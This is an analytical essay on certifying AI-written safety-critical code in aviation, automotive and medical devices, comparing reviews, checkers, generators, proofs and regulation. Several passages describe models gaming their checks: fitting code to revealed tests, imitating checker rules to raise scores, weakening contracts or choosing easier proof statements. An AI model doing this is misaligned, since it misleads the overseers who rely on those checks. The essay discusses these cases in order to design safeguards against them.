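Code review can also use diversity better than voting does, because a development team can stop and investigate any disagreement, while a voting system has to choose an answer immediately and discards the minority view. In the Colombian study, all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. If a person had correctly resolved every disagreement, at most 1.6% of the final answers would have been wrong, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone. In the engine-speed example, a single dissenting model would be enough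 to make an engineer recheck the word "within".

Adding reviewers can also add false alarms. Five reviewers that each reject 2% of correct modules would together flag at most 10% of them, which engineers could probably handle. Adding one reviewer that rejects 59% of correct modules would produce more warnings than engineers could handle, and they might start to dismiss warnings without reading them. A team should therefore choose reviewers that each catch faults the others miss, and drop any whose warnings are mostly wrong.

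The argument is strongest when the models add to the existing checks. A project that runs five AI reviewers before the human review, and claims no certification credit for them, keeps the same independence and may find more faults. If it cancels the human review because all five agree, it is relying on their agreement as evidence, and that evidence is weakest for requirements that every model misreads.

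## Certifying machine-written code with less human reading

A code model can stay unqualified, as most compilers do, if something else verifies its code. A project can arrange this verification in at least five ways.

| Route | What the project trusts | What people still read | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | The reviewers, and the tests after them | Requirements, design and all the code | The reviewer of each item |
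| Qualified checkers settle single objectives | Each checker, for its own objective | Requirements, design, and the code for the remaining objectives | The reviewers, and the engineers who qualified each checker for this use |
| The model draws a design that a qualified generator turns into code | The generator | Requirements and the design | The reviewer of the design |
| The model writes code and a proof | The proof checker, and whatever translates the code into logic | Requirements and the formal statements | Whoever approves the formal statements |
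| The applicant argues an alternative means of compliance | The argument and its evidence | Whatever the argument depends on | The applicant, with the authority's agreement |

The applicant remains responsible for verification whichever route it takes. The authority doesn't approve source code separately. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, the authority's certificate records its finding that the aircraft follows an approved design and that the design meets the airworthiness requirements.

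### What tools can settle

How much code reading a project can drop depends on DO-178C's six source-code objectives, because tools handle some of them much better than others.

| Objective | What a tool can settle | What needs judgement or a formal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with low-level requirements | Almost nothing if the requirement is an English sentence; the function's results if it is a formula | Whether the formula means what the engineers intended |
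| Compliance with the architecture | Whether components call each other and share data only as a machine-readable design allows | Whether each component does the job the design gives it |
| Verifiability | Excessive complexity and some unreachable statements | Whether testers can control every input and observe every result |
| Conformance to standards | Most coding rules | Rules about meaning, such as clear names, and the reasons for any deviation |
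| Traceability | Whether every requirement and every piece of code has a link | Whether the link is true |
| Accuracy and consistency | Overflow, division by zero, variables read before they are set, running time | Whether the assumed input ranges hold and the arithmetic is precise enough |

If the rudder limiter's requirement stays in English rather than a formal notation, tools could find no problems with the code's coding rules, overflow or trace links and still miss that the code has 500 where the requirement has 5000.

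An experiment by Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities shows which of a model's mistakes tools can catch and which are left to people. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, six models each wrote four driving functions in Python 20 times, and a simulator tested the results. GPT-4 succeeded in all 20 attempts at a function that brakes above a set speed, but in only six at adaptive cruise control and one at a function that swerves to avoid a collision. The other five models never succeeded at the swerve function. All six models are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the kinds of mistake they made are still informative.

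Most of the models wrote code that divided by the difference in speed between two cars, which is zero when both drive equally fast. An analyser for run-time errors can find this division by zero. One model often assumed that the first car in a list was the car ahead, and some GPT-4 versions used a safety threshold that made the car change lanes too late. A general-purpose analyser would miss both mistakes, because finding them requires a specification of which car matters and how much distance is safe.

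Traceability needs particular care with AI-written code. A model can attach a plausible requirement number to any line, including the debugging line that reacts to a request of 7777, and a tool will confirm that the link exists. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks such links automatically, but they acknowledge that it catches missing implementations and not incorrect ones.

### When people review everything

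If people review all the code, the project needs no new argument to the certification authority, because it treats the model like a fast programmer. The volume of code makes this difficult. Careful reviewers read about 200 lines an hour, so projects have a strong reason to discard bad code before anyone reads it.

Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) built such a filter at a carmaker and described it in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*. A model writes a driving function from a plain description, and a simulator runs it through traffic scenarios. A script turns the simulator's logs into a short report, for example that the car hit another at 13.3 seconds. The model then has one chance to correct the code using the report.

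For adaptive cruise control, six of GPT-4's 20 first versions passed every test, as did five of the 14 corrected ones. Reviewers would therefore have received 11 programs instead of 34. Corrections to the swerving function were less reliable. Six of the 20 corrected versions didn't run or stopped with an error in some scenarios, and only five of the other 14 passed more tests than before. The 26th of the 40 versions was the first to pass every test. But 20 rounds took less than an hour, so a project could make many more attempts.

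Nouri and colleagues then showed the tool to 11 experts at two carmakers. Seven called it very useful and the other four useful, but they still wanted people to review and test production code. The experts disagreed with some common complaints about AI-written code. Three who had reviewed such code found it easy to understand, and one of them found it easier than code written by people.

A test becomes weaker evidence once the model receives its result, because the model may fit its code to that test. For this reason, *Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes a similar loop for C++ that withholds the details of failed unit tests from the model. The filter at the carmaker reveals such details, so a project that uses it should withhold some scenarios from the model for a final check.

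If filtering lets through only programs that have passed their tests, reviewers will also find fewer faults and may stop looking hard. The paper on the six-model experiment suggests mixing some failed versions into the review to see whether reviewers reject them. A project that did this would learn how many faults its reviewers miss, which a signed review record doesn't show.

### Qualified checkers for single objectives

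A qualified checker removes one objective from the reviewers' list and works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code. The risk is that people infer too much from a good score.

Counts of rule violations can be misleading, as an early comparison shows. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for checksum code that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. None succeeded, and an analyser found between 13 and 67 violations in programs of 52 to 69 lines. The program with the fewest violations, from DeepSeek, didn't compile. Of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program, 12 came from a single line of test data. ChatGPT also repaired a violation in the checksum code when Umer pointed it out, so feeding the analyser's findings back to the models might have removed many of the violations.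 The comparison can't rank the models because it used only one prompt for each.

Pavel and Zolfaghari (2025), in *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found more basic errors. They gave three models an automotive coding task with increasing amounts of help, and the resulting code contained many syntax errors and references to things that didn't exist. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced a correct solution, and only when the prompt included both a description of the vehicle's signals and a skeleton of the code. Compilers and analysers catch most errors of this kind, so these errors are more a waste of time than a safety risk.

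The automotive supplier AUMOVIO provided a more realistic test in October 2026. Zinovyeva and colleagues took more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, paired each with its requirements and design information, and held back 822 for evaluation. Models rewrote those 822, and automatic checkers compared the results with the engineers' originals, looking for patterns based on automotive coding and architecture rules. The table gives the average number of violations per function for the engineers and for three of the five model configurations.

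| Who wrote the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 32B, with the rules in its prompt | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, also trained on a selection of AUMOVIO's code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the rules in its prompt | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |

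In C, every model scored better on the checkers than the engineers whose code was already in production vehicles. Zinovyeva and colleagues examined the functions and concluded that the checkers rewarded unnecessary checks. For example, a steering limiter may receive the memory address of the vehicle's speed from a component that has already confirmed the address is valid. An engineer who knows this leaves out a second check, but the checker examines only the limiter and counts a violation. The models put such checks almost everywhere, so they scored well.

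The extra checks take up memory and complicate the analysis of running time. In aviation, a check that can never fail could also leave a gap in structural coverage that engineers would have to explain. In C++, where more of the rules concerned the company's own conventions, the engineers did better than every model on coding patterns.

These checkers match text patterns and can't follow data through a program, so a project should use established analysers for certification evidence, as Zinovyeva and colleagues themselves say. Even with better tools, a model that has the checker's rules in its prompt can raise its score by imitating what the checker looks for.

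Nine AUMOVIO developers also tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. They could ask it to generate, edit or verify code. Verification was selected four times and the other two functions three times each, and developers used it to check code they had written themselves. Only one of the nine said the assistant's output always followed the rules, although code from the same models had scored better than human code on the C checkers. The survey results are all self-reported, and nobody recorded how much generated code ended up in a product.

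### A design model and a qualified generator

A language model could draw the limiter as a diagram in a tool such as SCADE Suite, and a qualified generator could turn the diagram into C. The generator's qualification would cover the six source-code objectives, just as it does when an engineer draws the diagram. People would compare the diagram with the high-level requirements instead of reading the C. At Levels A and B, someone other than the developer would have to do most of that comparison, and the engineer who prompted the model would presumably count as the developer.

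Having the language model draw the diagram is the easiest way to drop code reading under the present rules, because only the diagram's author changes and people check the diagram anyway. It also limits the mistakes the model can make, since a diagram can't contain a stray pointer and the design tool rejects mismatched types before anyone looks at the diagram.

Wei and colleagues considered a version of this route for robots and decided against it. There are hundreds of millions of public Java files, but public designs in RoboChart, their modelling language, number in the low hundreds, so a language model has been trained on far more Java. They also expected the model to respond better to corrections phrased in terms of Java. The generator would need qualification, and most real systems contain older or hand-written modules that the diagram doesn't cover.

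The point about qualification matters little to a company that already owns a qualified generator. A shortage of training data makes the model less productive without making a carefully reviewed diagram less safe. Older code is the real restriction, because hand-written modules and the connections to them still need their own review.

### Code with a proof

If a sound checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it, or how many attempts failed first. This is a large advantage over testing, where each round of feedback helps the model fit its code to the tests. However, the model must not be able to change the statement it has to prove, or it could choose an easier one.

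For the limiter, an engineer would write the statement that in flight, a request above 5000 gives a command of 5000, and that in every other case the command equals the request. The model would supply the code and any hints the checker needs. Code that compared the request with 500 instead of 5000 would fail the check every time.

Wei and colleagues tested a related idea in June 2026 with a system called FORGE. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote Java controllers of 221 to 618 lines for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. FORGE translated each controller into three formal descriptions, one for each verification program. Dafny checked every change of operating mode against a contract stating what must hold before and after the change. FDR4 searched for cases where the controller gets stuck or loops forever. Isabelle proved that every mode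 has a way to continue and that certain conditions always hold. FORGE turned each failure into a correction for the model's next attempt.

| Condition | Runs | Runs that passed all three verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 30 | 0 |
| Feedback from compiling and translating only | 15 | 0 |
| Feedback from the verifiers as well | 15 | 15 |

The successful runs took two or three attempts. The zero in the first row makes the model look worse than it was, because it reflects minor errors rather than dangerous behaviour. All ten programs for the gas-detecting robot failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained a clash with a reserved word. The comparison between the second and third rows is better evidence that feedback from the verifiers helped.

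The proofs can show that a controller never gets stuck and that its mode changes are consistent, but not that its thresholds are right. FORGE derives the Dafny contracts from the Java code, not from the written requirements. If the model mistakenly wrote 500 in a controller's condition, the contract would probably contain 500 too, and the two would agree. The thresholds have to be checked by a person or against a separate formal requirement.

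Early versions of FORGE also produced trivially true contracts, so a program could pass without the verifiers proving anything about it. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added an automatic audit for empty statements. The translation is another weak point because it relies on roughly 9,200 lines of scripts, many times the length of the controllers. If a script mistranslates the Java, the proof applies to a different program. Wei and colleagues accept that nobody has qualified these scripts or shown that they preserve the code's meaning, and they describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review.

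One advertised benefit of FORGE is that developers never have to read the formal descriptions, but an example in *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) shows why somebody should. A short C function adds two stored numbers and writes the sum to a location the caller chooses. It first copies the first number to that location, then adds the second. If the numbers are 3 and 5 and the chosen location is separate from both, the result is 8. But if the caller chooses the location where the 5 is stored, the copy overwrites the 5 with a 3, and the stored sum is 6.

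An earlier AI-based tool wrote a contract for this function, and the proof checker Frama-C, which also checks Airbus's unit proofs, proved all of it. The contract still allowed the faulty call because it didn't require the two memory areas to be separate. Frama-C also proved an even weaker contract, which a language model wrote from the code alone and which stated only that the function returns 0 or −1.

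AutoFraming analyses the program to find such memory conditions and rejects any contract in which the model has deleted or weakened them. It produced error-free conditions for 92.9% of 84 functions from real systems, almost three times the rate of the best earlier tool, and for 96.1% of 51 textbook examples. That leaves six faulty contracts in the first set and two in the second. Reviewers can't tell from the proof results which contracts are faulty, so they have to read every contract.

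### An alternative means of compliance

An applicant who can't meet DO-178C's objectives with AI-written code may propose another way to show that the software is acceptable. The most developed proposal is a set of three Overarching Properties. A working group refined them between 2015 and 2019, and NASA wrote an explanation of them with substantial FAA support.

- Intent: the written description of the intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the system needs.
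- Correctness: the implementation does what that description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the implementation that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

For the limiter, intent covers whether 10 degrees is the right limit and what should happen when the flight signal is missing. Correctness covers whether the code has 5000 or 500, and innocuity covers the debugging line that reacts to 7777.

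The properties don't mention reviews, tests or authors, so an applicant could argue for correctness with a proof and no code reading, though arguing for intent would still require people. Innocuity is the hardest property to argue for when nobody has read the code, because the applicant has to show that nothing harmful is there. A complete statement of the limiter's results would rule out the debugging line, but the applicant would need separate evidence that the code doesn't run for too long or write to memory it shouldn't touch.

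*From Skepticism to Understanding* presents the properties as a framework for new means of compliance where standards are still evolving. The paper treats as misconceptions the claims that the properties are too abstract to be practical and that they have to be compatible with checklist-based compliance. The first claim still has some force. DO-178C gives an applicant 71 objectives at Level A, and assessors still disagree about what some of them mean. An applicant using the three properties has to construct the whole argument and then persuade an assessor that it's complete. Supporters hoped the FAA would eventually accept the properties in an advisory circular, which would at least settle whether such an argument is admissible.

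In June 2019, EASA and the FAA set up a joint task force with industry to develop a way of assessing alternative standards and methods. Its criteria first appeared in a June 2021 report, and the agencies' *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* followed in October 2023. An industry group could use such criteria to propose a standard for AI-written code, but a company with one product would find that much work hard to justify when it could review a diagram instead.

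### What regulators have said and approved

None of the trials shows that an authority would accept the code, and there is no report of an assessor examining the results. The Volvo functions were prototypes for early design work, written in Python, which isn't suitable for the final software. AUMOVIO evaluated the generated functions without compiling or running them, or comparing them with their requirements. Wei and colleagues say that certification would also need evidence about the development process, tool qualification, validated requirements and independence.

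Regulators have said little specifically about AI-written code, and for now the ordinary rules apply to it. In a September 2026 paper, EASA expects near-term uses of AI in aviation to be "incremental rather than dramatic" and mentions decision-support systems and tools that find patterns in safety data. EASA's rule that a tool needs qualification if nobody verifies the output would cover code models by implication. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* mentions interest in AI for uses ranging from offline applications to onboard autonomy, but it mainly covers assuring AI systems rather than conventional software written by AI. The FDA's 2026 guidance on software assurance leaves device code to older documents.

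No regulator appears to have publicly identified an approved aircraft, car or medical device that contains safety-critical code written by a language model. Such products may already exist without being publicly known, because public approval summaries seldom include how a company wrote its software, and a company that reviewed and tested all of its AI-written code would have no obvious reason to announce it.

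The boldest public claim comes from Innolitics, a consultancy that sells clearance services with a guarantee. Its *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that the FDA can clear a device even if a model wrote the code and no person has read it, which the article calls "dark code". It argues that compliance depends on the evidence around the code, not on the code itself, and that the FDA never sees the code.

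The claim's central legal point is sound, because IEC 62304 doesn't require anyone to read the code, even in class C. A manufacturer could in principle verify every unit by testing and submit truthful documents about code that nobody had read. But the article's precedents don't show that this has happened. They are command-line devices, software libraries, devices developed in short cycles and programs packaged in containers. What was new was how the software was delivered or the work was scheduled, and the article doesn't identify any of the devices as AI-written. It also counts 963 cleared devices that use AI, but the code in such a device may be entirely human-written.

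The article's advice is more cautious than its headline. It calls for "careful review and remediation" of the prototype. Under its list of good practices, generated code is finished only after a review of the changes and a sign-off. Innolitics is defending code that a model wrote and people then reviewed, which is much easier to accept.

Its main technical proposal is to wrap the generated code in conventional software that checks the inputs and outputs. The article's example, a program that detects heart failure, is hypothetical. In the infusion pump, if the limiter has 500 in its comparison, a nurse who asks for 2 millilitres an hour gets 10. A wrapper that only checks whether the command is within the permitted range will let this through, because 10 is the permitted maximum. One that also checks that the command never exceeds the request would stop it, but somebody has to think of that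 check, and a reviewer has to notice if it's missing.

### Where the reading goes

Every method that reduces code reading gives people something else to read, whether a diagram, a formal statement, a wrapper or an argument. Whether this saves much work depends on how long the new material is compared with the code.

The formal statement for an integer square root is only that the result *r* satisfies *r*² ≤ *x* < (*r* + 1)², while a fast implementation might take 30 lines that are hard to follow. For the limiter, the formal statement is about as long as the code and has the same structure, so a reviewer could miss a 500 in either. Proof therefore saves the most reading where a result is easy to describe but hard to compute. It would save less for control software with many limits and mode changes.

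The FORGE controllers, which have one written requirement for every eight to twelve lines of Java, give a rough idea of how much reading time could be saved. The underwater vehicle's controller has 613 lines, which would take about three hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Reviewing its 51 requirements at four minutes each would take almost three and a half hours. People have to review the requirements in any case, so not reading the code would save a little under half of the total time. Any formal statements that people also had to read would reduce the saving.

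Moving reviewers towards requirements puts them where most of the mistakes in the Rolls-Royce data were. But code reviewers also recheck the requirements and design, and a project that stops reading code loses that check. Some of the saved hours would be well spent on another review of the requirements by someone new to them.

Reading formal statements also takes unusual skills. The missing condition in the AutoFraming example is easy to overlook because every line that is in the contract is true. If models write these statements too, they can produce them far faster than qualified people can read them, which is the same problem the project had with code. Planting failed programs in a code review has an equivalent that would work here. Engineers could remove a condition from some of the contracts, mix them with the rest, and count how many of the altered ones reviewers catch.
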